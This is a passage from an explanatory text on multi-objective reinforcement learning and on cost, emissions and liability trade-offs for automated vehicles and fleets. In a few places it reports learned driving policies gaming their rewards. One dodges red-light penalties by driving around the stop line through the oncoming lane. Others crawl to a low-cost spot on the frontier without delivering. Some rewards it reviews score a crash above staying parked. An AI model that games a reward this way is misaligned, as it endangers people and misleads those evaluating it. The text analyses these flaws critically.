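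The ratio ρ measures how much more likely the action is after the adjustment. The clip removes any benefit from changing that likelihood by more than a fraction ε, often 0.2, in one round.

Suppose that braking early has an advantage of +0.2 on safety and −0.1 on time. With equal weights, the combined advantage is +0.05, so the update makes early braking more likely. With 20% of the weight on safety and 80% on time, the combined advantage is −0.04, so the update makes early braking less likely when the network receives those weights.

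The network's parameters stay fixed at run time. If someone changes the trade-off weights mid-trip, the next decision uses the new weights without retraining.

### Trading wages against electricity in a heavy truck

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, combined the two approaches for a 44-tonne electric truck. They trained one preference-conditioned network with PPO and used GPI-LS to choose the weights. Half of the training data came from the new weights and half from earlier ones, which helps the network retain earlier trade-offs. PPO produces action probabilities instead of the values q, so the team estimated the possible gain from the action given the highest probability by any trained policy. This estimate is a heuristic and lacks the guarantee that comes with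 accurate values.

The truck drives 3 km along a three-lane highway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. It picks one of eight actions, usually once a second: a time gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds, a desired speed 1 metre per second higher or lower, no change, or a lane change to the left or right. Fixed formulas turn the choice into acceleration and steering. The three rewards are all in euros:

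$$\mathbf{r}_t = \big(4.41\,[\text{arrived}] - 1000\,[\text{collision}],\;\; -\tfrac{50}{3600}\,\Delta t,\;\; -0.5\,e_t\big)$$

The driver costs €50 an hour and electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Δt is in seconds and $e_t$ is in kilowatt-hours. The €4.41 is the lowest possible cost of the trip plus a 20% profit. The €1,000 is the owner's share of an insurance claim. It equals 20 hours of the driver's wages and leaves out any harm to other people.

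Because the objectives are measured in euros, equal weights maximise profit. Doubling the weight on energy relative to the others has the same effect as doubling the price of electricity.

On an empty road at constant speed v, the study's figures for air drag and rolling resistance give a driver cost of 41.7/v euros and an energy cost of 1.08 + 0.0015v² euros. Minimising the weighted sum of the two gives

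$$v = 24.0\,\Big(\frac{w_{\text{driver}}}{w_{\text{energy}}}\Big)^{1/3} \text{ metres per second}$$

With equal weights, the best speed is 24.0 metres per second and the trip costs €3.68. Doubling the weight on energy lowers the best speed to 19.1 metres per second. This frontier is convex, so varying the linear weights can find every point on it.

Pathare and colleagues trained for a million steps at each of three traffic levels. They then tried 500 sets of weights, with five trips each, and kept the policies that had no collisions and that no other policy dominated on driver cost and energy cost.

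| Traffic | Policies on the frontier | Arrived on all five trips | Average speed of those, m/s | Energy cost, € | Driver cost, € |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0 to 23.0 | 1.63 to 2.35 | 2.20 to 1.80 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 19.4 to 22.1 | 1.78 to 2.16 | 2.15 to 1.85 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 18.4 to 20.5 | 1.63 to 1.84 | 2.17 to 1.95 |

On the empty road, the formula closely predicts the costs of the slower policies. At 20.0 metres per second, the learned policy's costs of €1.68 and €2.08 exactly match the formula. At 23.0 metres per second, the truck used €2.35 of energy, while the formula gives €1.87. Acceleration is a likely reason for the difference. Taking 44 tonnes from 20 to 24 metres per second uses about €0.54 of electricity, which the formula leaves out because it assumes constant speed.

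Some policies on these frontiers never deliver the load. In medium traffic, one averaged 1.4 metres per second and covered 371 metres before the simulation stopped after 200 steps. Its energy cost was €0.12, the lowest of any policy, so no other policy dominates it on the two costs, which exclude the reward for arriving. Discounting may also encourage driving this slowly, because with γ = 0.98 the reward for arriving 150 steps later is worth only about €0.21 at the start of the trip.

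Passing the collision filter is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that crashed on one trip in ten would still complete five trips without a collision 59% of the time.

For comparison, the team ran GPI-LS with a deep Q-network (DQN), an older method that learns a value for each action. Both versions trained for 500,000 steps in medium traffic. The PPO version found more collision-free policies, over a wider range of costs. The team also computed two averages, in weighted euros per trip, over 50 sets of weights:

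| | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy available for each set of weights | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| Policy the network returned for those weights | −0.30 | −22.7 |

The −22.7 probably reflects occasional crashes, since each collision costs €1,000 and everything else costs a few euros. Its uncertainty is also large, at ±21. For the PPO version, the difference between 0.34 and −0.30 suggests that asking for a trade-off doesn't always produce the best policy the network has for it, although part of the difference could be noise because the lower figure has an uncertainty of ±0.38.

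A safety filter also blocks the truck from changing lanes unless the gaps ahead in both lanes and behind in the new lane stay large enough during the four-second manoeuvre. When the team removed the filter, fewer collision-free policies remained on the frontier, and those that usually arrived cost more to run. Some of the truck's safety therefore comes from the filter, which applies whatever the weights.

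### Judging candidate trajectories on several objectives

*EvaDrive* finds a Pareto frontier among candidate trajectories for each driving decision. One module drafts 64 candidates from three camera images and the car's recent motion. A diffusion model, a type of network that turns noise into realistic examples, then refines them in a single step. A critic scores each candidate separately on each objective. The system sorts the candidates by dominance, as NSGA-II does, and uses a sample of the undominated ones to guide a second round of 64.

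Two rounds take 69 milliseconds. A third round doesn't improve the plans, and a fourth makes them worse, possibly because the candidates become too similar. On average, 8.5 candidates are undominated with two rounds, but only 3.2 with four.

EvaDrive reached 94.9 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded scenes, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 94.0. The team started from a version that scored 83.1. Scoring the objectives separately added 3.6 points, and guiding the next round with undominated candidates added only 0.5.

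In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, EvaDrive succeeded on 40.5% of routes, compared with 35.0% for DriveTransformer. EvaDrive had a slightly lower overall driving score (64.96 against 65.02) and a less comfortable ride, so neither system dominates the other.

The paper presents the method as free of scalarisation, but training still maximises a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Changing those weights produces different driving styles, as the NAVSIM scores show:

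| Weights | No collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Learned during training | 89.3 | 76.5 | 87.2 |

The aggressive style has the highest overall score, but its shortfall on collisions is 1.3 points, versus 0.9 for the conservative style. The paper lists the weights in two different orders, so it is hard to tell which weight caused which change.

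The last row comes from an experiment in which the training process set the weights itself. It put the weight on whatever was easiest to improve, and the resulting policy was worse than every hand-set style on all five measures. Learned weights tend to favor easy objectives, so a person still has to set them.

### Random weights in self-play

The largest experiment with random weights is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy in a fast simulator called Gigaflow without any human driving data. Copies of the policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each copy had its own random weights, for example from 0 to 3 for collisions and from 0 to 1 for running a red light. A copy could observe its own weights but not the others', so it had to cope with drivers whose habits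 it didn't know. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under 10 days.

The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, which uses recorded city traffic, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best specialised system. Its driving style can also be adjusted. For instance, lowering the red-light weight makes it more willing to run red lights to reach its goal.

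When the team gave every vehicle careful weights, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. The comparison favours the policy, because every other driver in the simulation was a careful copy of it. Pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well but are incompatible with people, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

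To find out which weights matter most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove recorded scenes with 200 random settings and compared the trajectories. The six most influential settings concerned lane position, comfort, alignment with the lane and how close the car had to get to its goal. The collision weight was not among them, probably because the policy avoids collisions in ordinary traffic at almost any setting, so this weight would matter mainly in rare, dangerous situations.

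Other teams have since taken up the idea. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with random weights and then used it to teach a second network that drives from images. In a photorealistic simulator, the second network scored 38.5 on average, slightly ahead of the best rival trained on human driving, which scored 38.1.

Giving a policy weights as input can reduce its performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a self-play policy without these inputs scored 99.29% on recorded scenes, while a version that received three weights the way Gigaflow does scored 94.70%.

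Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the Gigaflow approach with a network about a tenth of the size. Their policy reached a driving score of about 30 on standard CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes avoided the penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. The team had set the red-light weight to its maximum, but this couldn't prevent violations that the reward didn't penalise.

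### Rare crashes and extreme weights

At highway speed, the truck's million training steps cover roughly 20,000 km, a small fraction of the distance US drivers travel per police-reported crash. An untrained policy crashes often and learns from it, but as the policy improves, it has almost no crashes left to learn from.

Gigaflow reduces this problem by discarding every action whose advantage is less than 1% of the typical maximum, which removes about 80% of the data. In a smaller training run, this more than doubled the speed and gave a more robust policy. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake without warning. The policy can still learn only from the kinds of crash that the simulation produces.

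The policy also gets little practice with weights near the edge of the training range. Gigaflow's careful setting puts five weights at their maximum. If the draws are independent, only one vehicle in 100,000 has all five in the top tenth of their ranges. Gigaflow's run was long enough to include about 8,000 such simulated trips, but a run a thousand times shorter would include about eight. The training does not show how the policy would drive with a collision weight of 10, which is far outside the range, and none of these studies tested such weights.

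The truck's weights add up to 1, so the range covers every possible weighting, including a safety weight of zero. At that setting a crash carries no penalty, and it saves wages and electricity by ending the trip. With the other two weights equal, crashing immediately is the best choice whenever the safety weight is below about 0.2%. Pathare and colleagues left policies with collisions off their frontiers partly because early crashes make costs look very low.

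Low safety weights also lead to more collisions in self-play. Sisask and colleagues drew each vehicle's collision weight between 0 and 1. Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. If passengers could set this weight freely, some would pick a value that makes the car more dangerous to everyone around it.

Developers can limit this by using a fixed filter like the truck's, by training with strict priorities, which a later section covers, or by making part of the penalty independent of the weight. In Gigaflow, the penalty for a collision is the weight plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so at 15 metres per second it is 1.5 even when the weight is zero. Sisask and colleagues multiply the whole penalty by the weight, so a weight of zero removes the penalty.

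Restricting the range of weights users can choose is simpler still, and it matters for any driving mode a company sells to passengers. In the same experiment, vehicles that gave a low weight to staying on the road left it more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. Users limited to weights between 0.25 and 1 would therefore run about the same risk of leaving the road whichever they picked.

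## Cost, profit and emissions in the design of vehicles and fleets

Changing a car's sensors, its battery or the number of cars in a fleet takes money and years, whereas changing the weights of a trained policy costs almost nothing. These design choices also limit what any policy can do afterwards. A car that can see only 50 metres ahead can't drive safely at 100 km/h, whatever weights its policy is given. Cost and emissions matter more in these choices because they differ far more between two fleets than between two ways of changing lanes.

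### Joining components

Designers have to judge parts together because each part affects what the others need. A bigger battery gives a longer range but makes the car heavier, so the car uses more energy and needs a bigger battery still. Co-design is a mathematical method for finding the frontier of a whole system whose parts depend on one another. Engineers describe every component by what it provides and what it needs. A battery, for example, provides energy, and its needs are its cost and weight. The method mainly requires that a component never needs less when it has to provide more.

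Take an invented electric car that must travel 400 km on one charge.

1. Describe the parts. The car uses 0.12 kilowatt-hours per km, plus 0.00006 for each kilogram of battery. One type of battery stores 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and costs $80 per kilowatt-hour.
2. Join them. A battery of m kilograms has to store at least 400 × (0.12 + 0.00006m) kilowatt-hours, which is 48 + 0.024m.
3. Start from zero and repeat. A weightless battery would have to store 48 kilowatt-hours, which takes 320 kg. Carrying 320 kg raises the need to 55.7 kilowatt-hours, which takes 371 kg. The next rounds give 379 and then 381 kg, where the figure settles. The battery costs about $4,570.
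4. Do the same for the alternatives and drop the dominated ones. A lighter type that stores 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram at $120 per kilowatt-hour settles at 212 kg and $6,370. Neither battery dominates the other, so both stay.

Starting the calculation from zero guarantees the smallest battery that works. It also shows when a requirement cannot be met. For a range of 3,000 km, every extra kilogram of the first battery would require another 1.2 kg, so the calculated mass would grow without limit.

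The condition in the first paragraph saves a lot of work. If one battery is both heavier and more expensive than another that stores the same energy, it can't improve any car, so you can discard it without looking at the rest of the car. Only the remaining options go on to the next component. At the end you have the frontier of the whole system, without having had to weight the objectives against each other.

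### A frontier for Washington, D.C.

*Co-Design to Enable User-Friendly Tools to Assess the Impact of Future Mobility* (Zardini, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2020, since revised) applies the method to a city. The city can buy 0 to 5,000 automated electric cars in steps of 500, set their top speed from 20 to 50 mph in steps of 5, and run the subway at its present frequency, 50% more often or twice as often. These choices give 213 distinct designs.

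| Component | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Streets it can use, and its speed on them | Purchase price, cost per mile |
| Subway | Train frequency | Trains, operating money, CO2 |
| Transport network | Every requested trip | Cars, trains, miles driven, travel time, CO2 |

Every design must serve the same demand, 16,430 origin-destination pairs from the morning peak of 1 May 2017. The team multiplied the taxi trips by five to account for ride-hailing. A car may use a street only if it can reach 77% of the speed limit, so a 20 mph car cannot use streets with limits above 26 mph. For each design, an optimiser routes passengers and empty cars to minimise average travel time, including walking and waiting. The designs that no other design dominates form a Pareto frontier over travel time, total cost and CO2.

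Zardini and colleagues added CO2 to the cost at a fixed price so that they could draw the frontier in two dimensions. The paper gives the price as $40 per kilogram, which must be an error for $40 per tonne, because at the stated price today's trains alone would add $52 million a month, more than the total for the most expensive design. At $40 per tonne they add about $50,000 a month. Emissions therefore hardly affect the two-dimensional frontier, which is almost entirely a trade-off between money and time.

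With automation at $15,000 per car, four points on it are:

| Cost per month | Average trip | Design | Cost of each minute saved since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million | 25.3 minutes | No automated cars, present trains | |
| $15 million | about 23.3 | Not stated | $1 million |
| $18 million | 22.4 | 3,000 cars at 45 mph, present trains | about $3 million |
| $36 million | 20.7 | 4,000 cars at 50 mph, twice the trains | about $11 million |

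The last step is expensive because of the trains. Doubling them adds about $17 million a month in purchase and operating costs, while buying 4,000 cars costs $3.1 million a month over their five-year life. Improving the subway pays only from a budget of $23 million upwards. By comparison, Waymo's largest fleet, in San Francisco, had more than 1,200 cars in September 2026, according to Bloomberg estimates that Herger (2026) relays in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*

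An earlier version, *On the Co-Design of AV-Enabled Mobility Systems* (Zardini, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2020), shows how sensitive the frontier is to its inputs. It covers the same city with the same prices, but uses demand from another day in May and allows up to 6,000 cars. Its shortest average trip is 17.1 minutes, with 5,500 cars. The shortest average trips in the two versions differ by 3.6 minutes, about twice the time saved by the last $18 million in the table. In both versions, investment in cars becomes worthwhile before investment in trains, and this order is probably more reliable than the trip times.

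### How the cost of automation moves the frontier

Zardini and colleagues then changed the cost of automation. The table gives the average changes in the designs and the budget the city needs for the shortest average trip.

| Car plus automation | Budget per month | How the designs change |
|---|---|---|
| $32,000 + $15,000 at any speed | $36 million | |
| $32,000 + $20,000 (for 20 mph) to $150,000 (for 50 mph) | $45 million | Against the first row: 9% more cars, 15% slower, 14% more trains |
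| $26,000 + $3,700 to $13,000, a forecast for 2025 | $35 million | Against the second row: 10% fewer cars, 14% faster, 13% fewer trains |
| $32,000 + $500,000 at any speed | $68 million | Against the first row: 55% fewer cars, 65% more trains |

When speed is expensive, slower cars are better for the city. In the second row, 2,000 cars at 30 mph and 50% more trains cost $26 million a month, and the average trip is only 5% longer than with the $45 million design.

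The fastest design is the same under all four budgets, with 4,000 cars at 50 mph and the number of trains doubled. Spread over five years, each extra $1,000 per car adds $67,000 a month to the cost of this design, so anyone who knows today's price of sensors and computers can update this end of the frontier without running the model again. The $500,000 figure stands for research and development, which a company pays for once, however many cars it builds. Charging it to every car makes large fleets look more expensive than they would be.

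If a car drives 300,000 miles, 45% of them empty, $150,000 of automation adds 91 cents to the cost of each mile with a passenger, and $13,000 adds 8 cents.

The revised study adds two extensions. The first adds shared bikes, scooters and mopeds, which cut the shortest trip time achievable for $45 million from 20.7 to 18.8 minutes. With the forecast costs for 2025, the gain shrinks to 6%, so cheaper automation makes them less useful. The second requires fares to cover half of all costs. This creates a loop like the one between the battery and the car, because higher fares bring in money but also change which routes passengers take. The fastest design that met this requirement had 4,000 cars at 45 mph and 50% more trains, and charged 80 cents a mile for the cars, the lowest price the team allowed.

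### A frontier without a safety axis

Zardini and colleagues reduce automation to a top speed and leave accident rates to future work. In effect, a car in the model either can or can't drive safely at 40 mph. If two companies sold systems for that speed and one crashed twice as often, the model would distinguish them only by price, and the cheaper one would dominate regardless of its crash rate.

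The crashes left out of the analysis could be numerous. The cost totals imply that the 4,000 cars drive about 40 million miles a month. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would be about 27 injury crashes a month. Some of those miles replace more dangerous taxi rides, but others replace safer subway rides. Crashes also become more severe with speed. A slower fleet with more trains is not on the present frontier, but it might well be on one that included injuries.

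Co-design could include safety by treating expected injuries as a resource the car component requires, alongside money. Co-design assumes that better performance never requires fewer resources, and this would probably hold here, because a system that drives faster at the same crash rate should never cost less. It would be hard to measure how the crash rate depends on spending, since companies rarely publish either figure.

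Other simplifications affect travel time and cost:

- Passengers wait five minutes for a car whether the fleet has 500 cars or 5,000. The model therefore misses one of the main benefits of a large fleet.
- The optimiser routes everyone to minimise average time. A slightly slower routing with far fewer miles might be on the true frontier, but the search never considers it.
- The morning peak lasts all day. Each car covers more than 300 miles a day, and the limit on fleet size makes no allowance for charging.

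Assuming constant peak demand also makes the investments look more cost-effective than they are. The earlier version has about 24 trips a second, so saving a minute per trip would save about a million hours a month. The first step in the frontier table would then cost $1 per hour saved and the last about $10. In a real city, demand falls outside the peak while most of the costs remain, so each hour saved would cost several times more. The first published version, *Towards a Co-Design Framework for Future Mobility Systems* (Zardini, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2019), describes its results as upper bounds on what co-design could achieve, partly because it assumes a single authority controls everything.

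### Sharing rides

The D.C. cars carry one customer at a time. Putting several passengers in a car saves vehicles and energy but delays some passengers. Čáp and Alonso-Mora (2018), in *Multi-Objective Analysis of Ridesharing in Automated Mobility-on-Demand*, computed the frontier for 427 taxi trips requested in Manhattan within one minute on a Tuesday morning in 2013.

One objective is the total time the cars spend operating, and the other is the total delay compared with riding alone. First, the method lists every group of passengers that each car could serve without delaying anyone beyond a limit. A group of three is possible only if every pair within it is possible, so the method builds large groups from small ones and skips most combinations. Then an optimiser gives each car one group, or none, so that every passenger gets exactly one ride. Repeating this with different weights on the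 two objectives traces the frontier. With a limit of 25% of each passenger's time when riding alone, three of its points are:

| Plan | Vehicle time | Cars used | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 100% | 422 | 0 seconds |
| Some sharing | 93% | 387 | 4 seconds |
| Lowest operating cost | 76% | 292 | 48 seconds |

The first step saves about 10 seconds of vehicle time for each second of passenger delay it adds, and the next saves about 2. The middle plan uses weights of 0.85 on delay and 0.15 on vehicle time, so a change has to save at least 5.7 seconds of vehicle time for each second of delay it adds.

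The method uses a weighted sum, so it misses any plan on a non-convex part of the frontier. Čáp and Alonso-Mora accept this because the remaining plans still show the shape of the trade-off. A bigger limitation is that each plan ends with the last drop-off, so the frontier leaves out the empty drive to the next passenger.

Ride sharing works better where demand is dense. In a test with random trips in a square, sharing could cut vehicle time by 6% with an average delay of 2% when there were 50 trips. With 200 trips in the same space and time, it could cut vehicle time by 12% with a delay of 1.8%. A company that starts with a small fleet and few riders therefore faces a worse frontier than it would after growing, which may discourage it from offering shared rides.

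### Empty miles and total emissions

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles there now carry no passenger. Earlier estimates are slightly lower. *Why, Robot* (Streetsblog, 2026) covers a study that put the share at about 45%, close to that of regular taxis. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Streetsblog, 2026) describes a Hunter College report that gives 0.71 empty miles for every mile, presumably every mile with a passenger, or 42% of the total. The report's figure for Uber and Lyft in New York is 0.49, or 33%.

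Robotaxis do about as badly as ordinary taxis and worse than ride-hailing cars in New York. The New York comparison is not quite fair, since cars in a denser city travel less between passengers.

Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its next passenger. If n idle cars are scattered at random over an area A, the nearest one is on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$$

away in a straight line. With 100 idle cars over 400 square kilometres that is 1 km, and with 400 it is 500 metres. More idle cars mean shorter waits and shorter empty trips, but each one costs money while earning nothing. Parking a car after a drop-off saves miles, while sending it to a busier district shortens the next passenger's wait. An operator thus has its own frontier of waiting time, empty miles and fleet cost.

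Empty miles can cancel the emissions advantage of an electric car. A robotaxi might use 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 km to move and another 5 to run a 1-kilowatt computer at an average speed of 20 km/h. On a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it would cause 92 grams of emissions per km driven.

| Robotaxi | Grams of CO2 per km with a passenger |
|---|---|
| 45% of distance empty | 167 |
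| Same, with a 0.5-kilowatt computer | 149 |
| 33% of distance empty | 137 |
| 45% empty, on a grid at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour | 21 |

On the dirtier grid, the robotaxi emits more than a private petrol car emitting 140 grams per km until its operator cuts the empty distance, but on the clean grid it emits far less whatever the operator does. These figures cover driving only and leave out emissions from making the cars and fuel.

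The computer also changes which speed uses the least energy. At a power of P watts it uses P/v joules per metre, while air drag on a typical car takes about 0.36v². Their sum is lowest at

$$v = \left(\frac{P}{0.72}\right)^{1/3}$$

which is 40 km/h for a 1-kilowatt computer and 51 km/h for a 2-kilowatt one, ignoring motor losses. Below that speed, driving more slowly wastes energy as well as time, so slowing down no longer trades one objective for another.

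Extra travel can raise total deaths as well as total emissions. Geary and Danks, in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example in which automation makes driving 10% safer per mile but increases driving by 20%, so US road deaths rise from 30,000 to 32,400 a year. If mileage grows by a fraction g, harm per mile has to fall by at least g/(1 + g) to keep total harm from rising, which is about 17% for a 20% increase.

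Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much larger than the 10% in this example. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, mileage could grow more than fivefold before total injuries rose. Emissions per mile do not fall nearly as much where electricity comes mainly from fossil fuels, and automated cars still take up road space. More travel is therefore likely to cancel the gains in emissions and congestion long before it cancels the gain in injuries. *Sustainability of autonomous cars*, a review of 49 earlier reviews by de Leo and Miragliotta, also finds that the environmental benefits are largest when automation is combined with electric drive, and that extra travel may limit them.

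### How far profit and fuel economy conflict

Manufacturers choose vehicle designs for profit, while the public would like vehicles to burn less fuel. Frischknecht and Papalambros (2008), in *A Pareto Approach to Aligning Public and Private Objectives in Vehicle Design*, measured how far these goals conflict. They studied petrol crossovers with human drivers, but the method would work for any vehicle.

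The simulated market has nine models based roughly on 2007 cars. One firm chooses its car's dimensions, engine and price, while its eight competitors change only their prices. Buyers weigh price, fuel use, acceleration and styling. The firm and its competitors take turns adjusting until prices settle. Repeating this with a stricter minimum fuel economy each time traces the frontier, an approach called the epsilon-constraint method.

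The most profitable car uses 12.8 litres per 100 km, reaches 60 mph in 7.2 seconds and earns $543 million a year. The most economical uses 11.1 litres and takes 9.8 seconds. Frischknecht and Papalambros measure the conflict partly by the area and shape of the rectangle that encloses the frontier. A smaller rectangle means that the choice between designs matters less.

| Scenario | Range of fuel use, litres per 100 km | Range of profit, $ million |
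|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.7 | 367 |
| Petrol at $4.51 a gallon instead of $2.40 | 0.6 | 261 |
| Buyers don't care about acceleration | 0.3 | 98 |
| Price ceiling of $22,000 | 1.4 | 185 |
| Price ceiling of $20,000 | 0.5 | 99 |

A smaller conflict between profit and fuel economy is not always better. The profit range is about $100 million in two scenarios, but for different reasons. When buyers stop caring about acceleration, the most profitable car is already close to the most economical one, so the firm and the public can both gain. The price ceiling, the only regulation in the study, narrows the range mainly by reducing profit, and many firms lose money under it. A more streamlined body improves the whole frontier but makes the rectangle larger, because the best attainable fuel economy improves by more than the fuel economy of the most profitable car.

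Along the frontier in most scenarios, profit falls gradually until the firm has made about half of the possible fuel saving, then falls steeply. A modest tax or subsidy might be enough to get a firm to make that first half, although Frischknecht and Papalambros did not test one. They warn against treating the results as market forecasts because the buyers' preferences come from 1977 data.

Automation could bring the acceleration scenario closer to reality. People who don't drive may care less about reaching 60 mph quickly, and passengers who are reading may prefer a gentler car. A robotaxi operator also pays for its own energy, so it has a direct reason to buy efficient vehicles. The conflict over distance remains, however, because an operator earns more when people travel more.

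### Liability as a price on harm

Fuel at least appears on somebody's bill. A cyclist's broken leg costs the manufacturer nothing unless the law makes it pay. In the standard economic model of liability, a maker spends s dollars per car on safety, and the car then causes expected harm of H(s) dollars over its life. Valuing injuries and deaths in dollars raises problems of its own. The maker pays a share q of the harm, so it chooses s to minimise

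$$s + q\,H(s)$$

and the best choice satisfies

$$-H'(s) = \frac{1}{q}$$

A maker that pays for a share q of the harm keeps spending until the last dollar prevents 1/q dollars of harm. If it pays for all the harm, it stops when the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm, which also minimizes the total cost to everyone. If it pays for a quarter, it stops when another dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm.

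Suppose a car would cause $60,000 of harm with no spending on safety, and each $5,000 spent halves that.

| Share of harm the maker pays | Spending on safety | Remaining harm | Maker's cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,300 | $7,200 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 50% | $10,300 | $14,400 | $17,500 | $24,700 |
| 25% | $5,300 | $28,900 | $12,500 | $34,100 |

Every level of spending here is on the frontier between cost and harm. Liability acts as the weight in a weighted sum, so it determines which point the maker picks. Halving the maker's share of the liability doubles the remaining harm and lowers the maker's own cost by $5,000.

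A maker that maximizes profit will therefore invest too little in safety whenever it expects to pay less than the full harm. Some victims never sue, and others can't prove that the software was at fault, which is hard without the car's data. A young company with $20 million in assets has little more to lose from a $100 million judgment than from a $20 million one. Courts can correct for missing claims by raising damages. If only half of the victims collect, doubling each award restores the full incentive. Higher damages don't help against a company that can't pay, but compulsory insurance does if the premium falls when the cars get safer.

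The automated truck's training reward has the same flaw, because its €1,000 collision penalty covers only the owner's share of an insurance claim.

The legal rule also affects how far people travel. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm its cars cause even if it was careful, so the remaining $7,200 of harm is added to the price of the car or the ride. Under negligence, the maker pays only if it fell below a required standard of care. If the standard is $15,300 of safety spending, the maker meets it and the victims bear the $7,200. The cars are equally safe under both rules, but they are cheaper under negligence, so people use them more and total harm is higher.

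A company seeking profit can also have reason to spend more on safety than its expected damages justify. Cruise, once Waymo's rival in California, suspended its service in October 2023 after a safety incident (Our World in Data, *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis*, 2026). Losing a whole business costs far more than compensating the victims of one crash, so the maker's effective share of the damages can exceed 100% for crashes that make the news.

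The effective share is close to zero for small harms spread across many people. A robotaxi that blocks a lane and delays 40 drivers by a minute each causes 40 minutes of delay in total, but nobody sues over a one-minute delay. Nobody sues over a gram of CO2 or an empty mile in heavy traffic either, so an operator will account for these harms only if a city or state charges for them or limits them.

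## What a single score hides

Liability puts a price on some harms and leaves others at zero. Any score that engineers use to train or test a driving policy also gives weight to some harms and none to others, but its weights are harder to see because they are in points rather than money. You can work them out by finding which changes cancel out in the score.

### Reading the prices from a score

In a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two objectives is the ratio of their weights. If a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 2 for each hard brake, one hard brake cancels 200 metres of progress. The self-play policies of Sisask and colleagues earned 0.25 points for each waypoint they reached. With the highest collision weight, the penalty for hitting another car at 10 metres per second was 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints. With a collision weight of 0.1, the penalty for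 the same crash was 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint, and the trip continued afterwards.

A score also implies how safe a car has to be before driving scores higher than staying parked. The crash rate at which the two are equal is the indifference point. To find it, Knox and colleagues compare three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. If G is the total score of a trip and p is the share of trips that arrive, driving and parking score the same when

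$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For every crash, the car then completes p/(1 − p) full trips and half of another. With trips of length L,

$$\text{km per crash} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\Big)L$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points per km on a 10 km trip and loses 200 points if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100, and crashing halfway scores 50 − 200 = −150. If p is the probability of arriving, driving has the same expected score as staying parked when 100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that rate the car completes 1.5 trips for every trip that ends in a crash, so it crashes once every 15 + 5 = 20 km.

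There is a shortcut when parking scores zero. With k points per km and a crash penalty of C, the first equation gives p/(1 − p) = C/(kL) − 1/2. Substituting this into the second cancels both the half and the trip length, which leaves

$$\text{km per crash} = \frac{C}{k}$$

With 10 points per km and a 200-point crash penalty, driving scores better than parking if the car averages more than 200/10 = 20 km between crashes. For parking to score better whenever a car crashes more than once in 500,000 km, the penalty has to be 5 million points. Raising the threshold to the US average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash would take 8.3 million.

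The score for staying parked matters too. If the designer also deducts 50 points whenever the car fails to arrive, whether it crashes or stays parked, the indifference point falls from 20 km to 15 km per crash, even though the crash penalty is the same.

### Rewards that rate a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues applied this test in a review first posted in 2021. They collected 19 papers on learned driving from leading venues and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison. In seven, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked. The other two scored staying parked higher but had very low indifference points. The table shows total scores per trip for five of the nine.

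| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrive | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator paper, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Hierarchical planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | None |
| Junctions with blocked views, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km per crash |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km per crash |

"None" means that driving beats parking even if every trip ends in a crash. (For LeTS-Drive, the review prints a crash score of −516, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its figure of 1.02 km includes that part.)

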